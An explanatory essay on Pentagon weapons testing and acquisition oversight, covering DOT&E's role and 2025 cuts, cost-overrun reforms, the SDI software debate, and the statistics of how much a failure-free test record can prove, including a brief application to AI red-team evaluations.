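The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the Pentagon office known as DOT&E. The military services run the tests, but the director must approve the plan before a major program begins its operational tests. The director also has a legal right to the program's data, judges afterwards whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works, and reports every year to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

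The law requires the office's director to report on a major weapon before full-rate production starts, but the report does not have to be favorable. A Defense Secretary can read that a weapon is ineffective and buy it anyway. CBS News writes that no weapon can go into full production without the office's "signoff", which overstates the office's power.

A reasonable argument for this limit is that testers can measure how often a weapon fails but have no special knowledge of how badly an army needs it, and a flawed weapon may still be better than the one it replaces. The drawback is that a finding helps only if somebody acts on it. Caspar Weinberger acted on the test findings when he cancelled the Sergeant York. But operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and its developers had not fully fixed the problem when the 2003 war began.

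### Shooting at loaded Bradleys

The director also oversees live-fire tests, which Congress required by law after a dispute over the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Bradley carries infantry into battle behind mostly aluminum armor. It also carries fuel, cannon shells and antitank missiles, all of which can burn or explode if a hit penetrates the armor.

In the mid-1980s Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who worked on testing in the Defense Secretary's office, wanted to fire Soviet-type antitank weapons at fully loaded Bradleys. The Army's ballistics researchers preferred to shoot at components and at vehicles without live ammunition, then estimate casualties with computer models. Their approach had practical advantages. A loaded vehicle might burn out after one hit, destroying an expensive target and much of the evidence, and a few such shots could not cover every place a shell might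 strike. Burton objected that nobody could trust the models' estimates of fire and blast until someone had compared them with hits on loaded vehicles.

In his memoir *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), Burton accuses the Army of arranging early tests to make the Bradley look safer than it was. He was a party to the quarrel, and the Army disputed his criticisms. But it went on to fire at loaded vehicles, and later Bradleys had more armor, liners to catch flying fragments, and ammunition arranged differently.

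Congress largely took Burton's side in 1986. Under the law it passed, a major system that carries people into combat cannot go beyond its first small production batches until testers have fired likely enemy munitions at it. The system must be loaded with the fuel and explosives it would carry in battle, and the testers must give priority to casualties among its users. The Defense Secretary can waive the full test as unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress and explain how the Pentagon will assess the system instead.

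The models remained useful because they let engineers study far more hits than anyone could afford to stage. But a shot at a loaded vehicle might reveal an effect that the models could not predict because their builders had left it out.

### What independence depends on

A tester's independence depends most on where its money comes from. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that their testers rely on the weapon programs to fund new digital test tools because they have no money of their own for them. Those testers have to ask a program to pay for tools that could expose its faults. DOT&E, by contrast, has its own budget, which CBS News put at roughly $377 million for fiscal 2025.

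The law also requires that the director be chosen "without regard to political affiliation" and only for fitness to do the job, as quoted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. The director reports directly to the Defense Secretary and Congress, so the officials who buy weapons cannot soften a bad result before the Secretary and Congress see it.

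Rank also matters at the Pentagon. The director's deputies used to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career civil servants. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), this put them roughly level with a two-star general when they dealt with the services' weapons buyers.

A legal right to data is of little use without access to it. DOT&E depends on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, to manage its raw test data and supply analysts. The services' testers have trouble getting data from manufacturers. Air Force testers told GAO that getting a contractor's models and data had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation, because they must rely on the officials who write the contract to request them.

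Publication lets people outside the Pentagon check what it has bought. The office's annual report for 2024 ran to 498 pages. Without a report like this, Congress has to rely on what the people running the programs choose to disclose, and they disclosed very little about the Sergeant York's durability test.

None of this protects the office from the Defense Secretary, who controls its staff and draws up its budget request.

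### Does testing cause delay or reveal it?

GAO said in its December 2025 review of test policy that testing is often just the "canary in the coal mine" for a weapon program whose plan was unrealistic from the start, though programs frequently cite problems found in testing as a reason they cannot deliver faster.

Suppose a test takes six months and reveals a fault that takes another 18 months to fix. Testing itself accounts for only six months of the two-year delay, though the program's manager may attribute all of it to testing. Without the test, troops would have received the weapon two years earlier with the fault still in it.

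Those six months still matter if troops need the weapon. Let *K* be the cost of a test, including the harm done by the delay, and *q* the chance that the weapon has a serious fault. If the test catches such a fault with probability *d*, and finding it in service would cost *H* more than finding it in the test, the test is worth running when

$$q\,d\,H > K$$

If *K* is 10 units, *H* is 100 and the test catches 80% of serious faults, the test is worthwhile when the chance of a serious fault is above 12.5%. If the fault would kill people, and *H* is 1,000, the threshold falls to 1.25%. But an urgent threat raises *K*. If *K* is 50 and *H* is 100, the threshold is 62.5%. People who disagree about testing often disagree about these quantities without stating them.

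Some of the delay comes from how the Pentagon tests. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had historically not shared their findings until somebody signed the final report, so engineers started repairs later than they could have. Navy testers said that many program managers put off testing while they deal with other problems, and the purchasing system gives managers no incentive to come to testers early.

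GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did little to change this. For the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending, major capability acquisition and the middle tier, the policies did not require programs to plan for repeated rounds of testing as the design develops. They were also inconsistent about involving testers early. Under the operational testing policy, testers were supposed to help shape a program's acquisition strategy, its overall plan for developing and buying the weapon, but the developmental testing policy had no such provision for major programs. Officials from nearly half the programs GAO reviewed said they had not asked testers for advice while drawing up that plan.

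So testers often arrive after the design is settled, when production may have begun and faults take longest to fix. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

GAO did not separate the delay caused by testing from the delay caused by the faults that testing exposed. Its earlier study, in 2015, of the independent testing office's effect on programs found few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule. More recent figures do not suggest that growing oversight slowed programs down. Their average expected time to a first capability rose from 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025, while the number of programs the office oversaw stayed fairly steady from 2021 to 2024. This is weak evidence, because the figures do not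 all cover the same programs and a count of programs does not measure how closely the office watched them.

### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30, keep only one senior executive and end its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. Bloomberg's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he presented the order as a way to save $300 million a year.

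That November he gave a broader argument for his changes to weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the main danger is troops having to fight without a weapon they need. But an undiscovered fault also puts troops at risk, so skipping a test can increase operational risk as well as acquisition risk.

The complaint about redundancy also has some merit. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organizations, and DOT&E partly duplicates their judgment. Congress wanted that duplication because the services' testers work for the organizations that want the weapons. A second set of testers matters less if the services' own testers are strong, but Warren and Norcross write that the services have been reducing their test capabilities too.

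*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts were at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project. Hegseth did not give this reason in his memo.

The office had cost about $377 million a year, so saving $300 million a year would cut almost 80% of its budget. Cancelling the Sergeant York avoided more than $2 billion in planned spending, over six times that yearly saving even before adjusting for inflation. Not all of this was due to the independent office, since the Army ran the tests. But an office of this size would need to prevent only a few such purchases to cover its cost.

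GAO reviewed the reorganization in June 2026 and listed the authorized civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
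| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team had nearly recovered by January 2026, while land warfare had about a quarter of its former posts.

Other accounts of the same GAO review give a higher starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 authorized posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, and Military Times and Senator Warren's office also use 126. The table may leave out posts in the two directorates that the reorganization abolished, one for networks, space and missile defense and the other for policy and emerging technologies. The office had recovered to about half its former size if it started with 89 posts, and to little more than a third if it started with 126.

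### A shorter list and fewer specialists

The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole decline. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had merged and the Pentagon had cancelled others. The office also decided that some programs no longer needed oversight. That last reason is the hardest to judge from outside, because an understaffed office has an obvious motive to reach that decision.

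Although the list of programs got shorter, each post had more of them to cover. There were about 3.0 programs per post before the cuts, using the lower starting figure of 89 posts, and 3.8 in January 2026. With a starting figure of 126 posts, the earlier ratio would be only 2.1. These ratios are rough because the post counts include administrative staff and leave out military officers.

The ratio also does not reflect the loss of specialists. Action officers, who each follow particular weapon programs, told GAO that they had inherited programs in fields they did not know well. They cited a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving radars. An officer without that background can still check that a test took place, but may not notice that the jamming was unrealistically weak.

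Because contractor support ended, action officers lost access for about two months to the test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses held for them, just as they were taking over the work of colleagues who had left. The office also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified programs.

The action officers warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They had watched their colleagues lose their jobs, so they were not neutral. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. It identified a greater risk but did not confirm that testers had missed any faulty weapon. The lack of a confirmed case is little comfort this early, because a fault that testers miss may not show up until the weapon has been in service for years.

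The office's oversight is thinnest for middle-tier programs, which use the Pentagon's faster purchasing route. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110. The law does not explicitly put them under the office's oversight, and action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Many middle-tier programs start with immature technology, which makes them a poor place to cut testing.

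### Staff, law and publication since the cuts

Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Senator Warren's office argues that the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law. The office had not delivered it by May 2026, though GAO says the office was still analyzing its workforce and workload in June, a year after the cuts. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its fiscal 2025 annual report, had already announced a study to find gaps in expertise in the Pentagon's remaining test workforce.

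The office also went almost ten months without an appointed director. Carroll Quade became acting director the day after Hegseth's order, and Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026, according to DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present*. Henninger told GAO that she was working to give the deputies supervisory rank, though at a lower grade than before.

Congress may change the law further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the office's deputy directors and on a repository for test data, two subjects GAO had raised as questions for Congress. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July 2026. In September, POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct, reported that negotiations with the Senate were still to come.

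The public has also lost its main source of information about the office's work. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the demands from Congress for an explanation. Warren and Norcross point out that the law requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version of any report that is classified or restricted, and that the missing reports had never been classified. Members of Congress can still ask the director for the findings, but reporters and outside researchers, who could follow a weapon's test record from year to year, now have to find copies elsewhere or depend on what the programs tell them.

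## Did the acquisition reforms correct the problem?

The independent test office was one of many attempts to stop the Pentagon from buying weapons based on promises. The cost data suggest that one set of reforms, in 1969, helped. Later reforms gave officials and Congress more information about troubled programs, but it is hard to find much effect on what weapons cost or how long they take. This record only partly supports the common account of steady correction, in which each scandal led to a reform that made the next scandal less likely.

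| Year | Reform | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | David Packard's "fly before you buy" rules | Programs had to demonstrate critical technologies before full development |
| 1982 | Nunn-McCurdy Act | The Pentagon had to tell Congress when a weapon's unit cost rose past set limits |
| 1986 | Packard Commission | Recommended a single acquisition chief, a shorter chain of command and more prototypes |
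| 2009 | Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act | Strengthened independent cost estimates and made cancellation the default after a very large overrun |
| 2015 | Middle tier of acquisition | Opened a five-year route outside the usual milestones |
| 2025 | Acquisition Transformation Strategy | Made speed the first priority and gave senior managers more power to move money between programs |

Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, issued the 1969 rules as deputy defense secretary. He returned in 1985 to lead the Packard Commission, which reported in 1986.

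### The reform that shows up in the costs

In the 1960s the Pentagon favored "total package" contracts. Companies competed for a single contract to develop, produce and usually help maintain a weapon, at prices set before anyone had built it. Packard banned these contracts and discouraged fixed prices for development. He also added a phase in which programs had to mature their critical technologies before entering full development, the point now called Milestone B.

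*Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, tested whether these rules and later ones had reduced cost growth. McNicol grouped programs by the acquisition policy and budget climate at the time they passed Milestone B, or its equivalent, between 1965 and 2009. For each of 156 finished programs, he compared the final cost per unit, including a share of development, with the estimate at that milestone, adjusting for inflation and changes in the number of units bought. Unit costs grew by 34% on average. They at least doubled in 14 programs and came in below the estimate in 28.

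The table gives the average growth for each group, with the number of programs in parentheses.

| Policy in force (fiscal years) | Started in lean budgets | Started in rising budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Before Packard's rules (1965–69) | 74% (16) | None |
| Packard's rules (1970–82) | 37% (49) | 13% (6) |
| After changes meant to limit new programs (1983–89) | 34% (11) | 20% (29) |
| New chain of command (1990–93, 2001–09) | 40% (15) | 2% (11) |
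| Clinton-era "Acquisition Reform" (1994–2000) | 31% (19) | None |

Average cost growth in years of tight budgets halved after Packard's rules, from 74% to 37%. If the rules had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this comparison alone is suggestive but not conclusive. The result is much stronger once McNicol adjusts for budgets and how long programs lasted.

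The clearest change was that extreme cost growth became rarer. Before Packard, three of 16 programs had cost growth of at least 134%, compared with only two of the 94 programs that started in lean years afterwards. The other 13 early programs averaged at most about 60%, still well above the later figures. But McNicol found no significant drop in the share of programs that overran by 50% or more.

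Packard made his changes together, so it is also unclear which did the most good. The ban on total package contracts lapsed in 1977, and three programs that started in the mid-1980s used similar contracts. Unit costs grew by 57% for the C-17 transport aircraft, 70% for the T-45 trainer and 123% for the JSTARS radar aircraft. McNicol thinks the change in contracts alone explains a substantial part of the improvement, so "fly before you buy" cannot explain all of it.

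The study found no such improvement after the later reforms. The chain of command recommended by the Packard Commission was fully in place by 1990, and programs that started under it when budgets were tight overran by 40%, slightly more than their predecessors. The groups are small and costs vary widely, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. McNicol's explanation is that Packard's review process survived largely intact. Many later changes renamed parts of it or had other aims, such as easier access to commercial technology.

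The study also leaves out programs that were unfinished in 2016, including four of the five programs from the late 1990s that had very high cost growth. The 2% figure has the same weakness, since it covers only programs that started after 2002 and had already finished.

### Lean budgets and low estimates

Budget conditions mattered nearly as much as Packard's rules. Over the whole period, unit costs grew by 42% in programs that started when money was tight and by 15% in those that started when budgets were rising. A low estimate helps a program get into the budget when the services have to compete harder for funds.

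Not all programs started in lean years had large overruns, however. Excluding the 1960s and the late 1990s, costs grew by only 15% in programs that finished before budgets recovered, compared with 45% in those that continued into one boom. Some of the programs that continued had probably started with too little money and used the boom to catch up. In others, the Pentagon may have used the extra money to buy a better weapon than it had first planned.

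An old Pentagon database helps separate the two. For 45 programs that started between 1987 and 2002, McNicol estimates that the average overrun of 37% breaks down roughly like this:

- 12 percentage points came from decisions to change what the weapon would do.
- 21 points came from unrealistic estimates at Milestone B.
- At most 4 points came from poor management and outside events afterwards.

Officials lost far more by believing the original estimate than by mismanaging the work that followed. They trusted the estimate too much at reviews meant to catch that mistake.

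A better estimate would not have saved most of the 21 points, because a weapon may cost about the same in the end whether or not its original price was accurate. The waste comes from delaying or shrinking other programs to cover the difference, and the one published estimate McNicol found put that waste at 2% to 8% of the original cost. Underpricing also distorts the choice of weapon, because an underpriced program can be chosen over an accurately priced one that would have been the better purchase.

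A program that finishes on budget may still have delivered less than planned. McNicol suggests that when no extra money is available, a low estimate often results in a weapon that performs worse than intended, and his cost figures cannot show this.

### A law that reports overruns

Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy wanted to embarrass the Pentagon into controlling cost overruns by making it report them. Senator John Tower complained in 1981 that such reports amounted to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off". The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that a program now has a "critical" breach when its unit cost rises 25% above its current estimate or 50% above its original one. The thresholds for a "significant" breach are 15% and 30%.

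For over 20 years the law had a large loophole, because it measured cost growth only against the current estimate, which the Pentagon could revise. If a missile's estimated cost rose by 14%, from $1 million to $1.14 million, officials could adopt the higher figure as the new estimate. After four such increases, the missile would cost about $1.69 million without a breach. In the fiscal 2006 defense act, Congress required growth to be measured against the original estimate as well, and 11 programs that had not been in breach immediately had significant breaches.

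The 2009 reform went further by requiring the Defense Secretary to end a program after a critical breach unless the Secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that its new cost estimate is reasonable. A program that continues must be restructured and receive milestone approval again.

The best evidence that reform helped is that breaches became less frequent afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of about 5.7 breaches a year over the 13 years from 1997, and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012. The 2006 change inflated the earlier figure, but without the 11 programs it added, the average would still be about 4.8 a year.

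Some of the credit may go to the 2009 act's better cost estimates. Some may also go to tight budgets, fewer new programs, the earlier cancellation of bad ones and unusually stable leadership in the Pentagon's acquisition office. According to the Congressional Research Service, few analysts credit the Nunn-McCurdy Act itself.

The law is better at informing Congress than at warning it early. Of 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, 20 came during production, when the Pentagon had made its largest commitments. Certification has also slowed. In 1983 the Defense Secretary had to certify a program within 97 days of the end of the quarter in which it breached, but by 2016 this could take 195 days or more.

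Some cost-breach warnings are misleading. The Pentagon cut its order for one small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600. Although each bomb had become cheaper to buy, the cut spread the development cost over fewer bombs and caused a breach. In another case, a program manager reportedly said that the Marine Corps had cut a helicopter order from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

### How a rule can exist and not bind

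Certification works as a waiver that the Pentagon grants to its own programs. There were 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, but the Congressional Research Service names only three programs from those years that ended after such a breach. Some programs breach repeatedly. One missile-warning satellite program accounted for four of the 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

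The Sentinel nuclear missile is a recent example. Project On Government Oversight's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* puts its cost growth at 81%, and the Defense Secretary still certified the program to continue. That may have been the right decision, since the missiles it is meant to replace are old. But a threat to cancel a program has little force when officials consider it indispensable, and such programs are often the most expensive.

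Congress can also change the threshold at which strict rules apply. The fiscal 2026 defense act raised the cost at which a program counts as "major", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). GAO now gives the threshold as more than $1 billion for research and development or $4.5 billion for procurement, up from about $525 million or $3.1 billion (in slightly older dollars) in mid-2025. Programs below the threshold do not have to report under Nunn-McCurdy.

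The middle tier of acquisition is the broadest exception to the earlier acquisition controls. Its programs do not legally count as "major", whatever their cost, so the Nunn-McCurdy limits on cost growth do not apply to them. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest programs in this tier.

Under Pentagon policy, middle-tier technology should be mature enough to meet the five-year limit, but it does not have to reach a particular readiness level. This allowed 18 of 40 programs to enter with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. GAO says that seven of the eight programs "currently on the pathway" still have immature technologies. It counts 23 current programs in all, so the eight must be a subset.

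Another 11 programs began without identifying their critical technologies. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle joined the middle tier in 2018 and took seven years to identify its critical technologies, several of which then turned out to be immature. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber started in the middle tier, moved to the standard route, and now expects to take 14 years in total to deliver a first capability.

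The middle-tier route worked for the F-15EX fighter, which entered with its critical technologies at technology readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is an updated version of an existing aircraft, so this one success is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could build something new. Of the four programs that entered the middle tier to field a system rather than a prototype, only one has fully moved to production.

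GAO found that the Pentagon mostly uses the middle tier to develop immature technologies because it has no other good way to get them ready for a large program, so managers who use it are not necessarily trying to avoid scrutiny. The Airborne Laser became a weapon program too early for much the same reason. GAO recommends requiring mature technology at the start or developing the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

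The Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* could help or hurt (the Pentagon has used the name "Department of War" since September 2025). Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues (2025), in *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*, call "speed to capability" its guiding principle. The strategy promises longer terms for program leaders and creates executives who can move money among the related programs they oversee. That flexibility would make it easier to drop a failing project without losing its funding.

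The strategy calls for plans to mature the technologies in middle-tier programs, which is what GAO wanted. But it suggests that readiness assessments of rapid prototypes could cover only how the parts fit together, which would miss a part that does not work. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Department of War Acquisition Reform* that several of the ideas are old and that the Pentagon has tried longer terms for program managers before. It is too early to measure results because most of the programs in GAO's 2026 assessment began under earlier rules.

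### Better information, similar results

The evidence that reforms improved detection is stronger than the evidence that they improved weapons. Congress now receives cost reports, explanations of large overruns and GAO's yearly assessments. Before its recent cuts, the independent test office also gave Congress a judgment from outside the programs. None of this proves that officials find faults sooner. In GAO's latest examples of cancelled programs, the M-10 Booker combat vehicle had spent more than seven years in development, the Constellation-class frigate more than five, and the OCX ground control system for GPS more than 13.

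Officials also did not become noticeably quicker to reject bad programs. In lean budget years, the Pentagon eventually cancelled about 13% of programs started before Packard's rules and 15% of those started in the decade after. Cost overruns were a poor predictor of cancellation. Of the 25 cancelled programs for which McNicol could estimate cost growth, only ten had overrun by 50% or more, while the Pentagon completed 43 programs with overruns that large.

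Delivery times have not improved either. Among the Pentagon's current major programs, the 43 that have delivered a first capability took 11 years on average, and the 17 with a future delivery date are forecast to take more than 12. That forecast is probably too low, because it leaves out six programs that have no new date, and eight others have postponed tests or production reviews without changing the delivery dates that depend on them.

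Modern weapons contain far more software than those of the 1970s, so the reforms may have prevented even longer delays, but nobody can rerun the same programs without the reforms to find out. There is no comparable long record of performance, which is a serious gap because McNicol considers performance usually more important than cost growth.

### The cost of too much caution

A stricter rule would have stopped some very good programs. The Black Hawk helicopter was one of the programs whose overruns led Congress to pass the Nunn-McCurdy Act. Its unit cost grew by 54% by McNicol's measure, but the Army kept buying it, and it has been the standard American utility helicopter for decades. The first GPS program overran by 85%, and GPS signals now guide ships, phones and missiles.

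The critics were right about the Black Hawk's cost, but its cost growth was poor evidence that the helicopter wasn't worth buying. A rule that automatically ended any program whose cost growth reached 50% would have stopped 43 of the 156 finished programs in McNicol's study, including the Black Hawk. Some of the 43 may have deserved to be cancelled. People remember the expensive programs that succeeded, and nobody knows how the cancelled ones would have turned out.

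Delay also does harm. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* argues that after a decade of development, the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. The Army had the same worry when it rushed the Sergeant York.

Delay often has causes other than caution, though. One example is OCX, the control system that GPS satellites needed for full use of their advanced capabilities. In 2019, GAO found that OCX's developers were not acting on user feedback and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. OCX also breached the Nunn-McCurdy limits, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), so officials had a formal opportunity to stop the program and did not take it. The Space Force now plans to improve the old control system instead, work it could have started years earlier.

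GAO favors committing to weapons in smaller steps. Its study of waste in weapons buying describes companies that review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back their largest investments until they have a proven basic version. They leave immature features for later models. GAO chose these companies because they were successful, so the comparison cannot prove that their methods caused the success. A missile also has to work in conditions that few commercial products face. Still, a buyer who works this way does not have to choose between waiting for the whole system and paying for it before it works. Only 16 of the 48 weapon programs GAO reviewed were building or planning a basic version that fully met its standard.

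## How much can testing prove about a system that has not met real conditions?

Buying a weapon in stages works best when soldiers can try an early version in real use. They can't do that with a shield against nuclear missiles, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war. In 1985, this problem set off a public argument among computer scientists over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete".

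The argument over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was about software. According to Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, the system would have about 30 minutes to deal with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. In a 1983 study, the Pentagon guessed that this would take ten million lines of code. In June 1985 David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from SDI's computing panel and explained why in eight short essays.

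### Parnas's argument

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a mechanical structure, small changes in load cause small changes in behavior, so if a steel beam holds ten tons in a test, an engineer can trust it with nine. Software has no such margin because it has an enormous number of separate states, and its behavior in one may reveal nothing about its behavior in the next. For example, a program that tracks 999 objects perfectly can crash on the thousandth.

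Programmers rely on trial and error. They release a program once the rate of new errors falls to a level their managers accept, then keep correcting it while people use it. Parnas knew of programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to make corrections, and he mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

SDI's programmers would get no such opportunity, because nobody could stage a realistic attack beforehand and the war would last only 30 to 90 minutes. The Patriot's record in the Gulf War supports Parnas on this point. The Army changed the missile's software six times during the conflict. GAO reports that crews had to shut their systems down for at least an hour or two to install each change, about as long as the whole war Parnas had in mind.

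Parnas's last premise is that nobody could write down what the software had to do. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. He concluded that even if the software happened to work, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help. He was most critical of AI programs that followed rules of thumb taken from human experts. Their builders added a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not handle. He trusted these programs even less than badly organized ordinary software, because nobody could tell when they would fail.

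### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were presenting a political opinion as computer science. His draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) says that no principle of computer science rules out a correct program of ten million lines, or of any other length. It cites AT&T's telephone switching software, which it puts at nearly 50 million lines, as a success. An earlier draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), puts the program at about ten million instructions and adds that it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it from end to end. McCarthy suggested simulating attacks harsher than any real one and mathematically proving parts of the defense software correct. He also pointed out that a defense does not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

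McCarthy was right that no theorem forbids reliable software of that size, and the ten-million figure was close to a guess because nobody had decided which sensors and weapons the software would control. But *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) points out that Parnas's argument did not depend on the program's length. The paper describes an MIT debate between Parnas and Chuck Seitz, a panel member who had not resigned. Seitz argued that a well-chosen hierarchical design would make the software reliable. In Bowyer's simplified summary, Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz answers "We can build it." That doesn't address the objection, and neither does much of McCarthy's reply.

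The telephone example is his best evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because switches handle real calls every day, engineers can repair them, and no enemy designs the calls to confuse them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that Bell's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year before a large outage in January 1990. That record came from years of service in many places. One program that worked the first time shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could have known beforehand that the program would work.

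McCarthy's point about deterrence is stronger. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally, whereas according to Adams the first phase of SDI was meant only to make Soviet planners less confident. An unproven shield might do that, because the attacker can't test it either. But a government that counted on the shield to save its cities would need much better evidence. Parnas was right that testing could not supply it, because even the harshest simulated attack can leave out the trick the enemy uses.

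### What a clean test record shows

Most systems are easier to test than SDI, and statistics can then put a number on what a clean record is worth. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials, drawn from the same mix of cases as real use, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

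$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Ten flawless demonstrations cannot rule out that a system fails a quarter of the time. If a failure does 200 times as much harm as a success does good, the system is worth using only if it fails less than about 0.5% of the time. Showing that takes about 600 trials without a failure.

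A buyer who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the formula to software that learns by trial and error, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 trials.

The same arithmetic applies to tests that send an AI model harmful requests to see whether it complies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would pass all 313 prompts in one well-known set 73% of the time. A clean result on the largest set it reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful answers. At that rate, a service that answers millions of such requests could still produce thousands of harmful answers.

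If one trial fails, testers need about 950 trials instead of 600 to show that the failure rate is below 0.5%. If they fix the fault, they have a different program and, strictly speaking, must start the count again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the repair may have introduced a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without trouble.

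It is easy to read the 95% as the probability that the system meets the target, but it isn't. It means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a calculation that starts from what the observer believed before the test. For someone with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another *t* hours:

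$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure would put its chance of running another 1,000 at only 50%, and its chance of running another 100 at about 91%. To be 99% sure that it would get through a 1,000-hour deployment, the observer would first need to see 99,000 hours without a failure.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Some systems need far higher reliability than any of these figures. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the total risk is higher because each aircraft has several critical systems.

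Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy around the clock would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

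Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten testing by much, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

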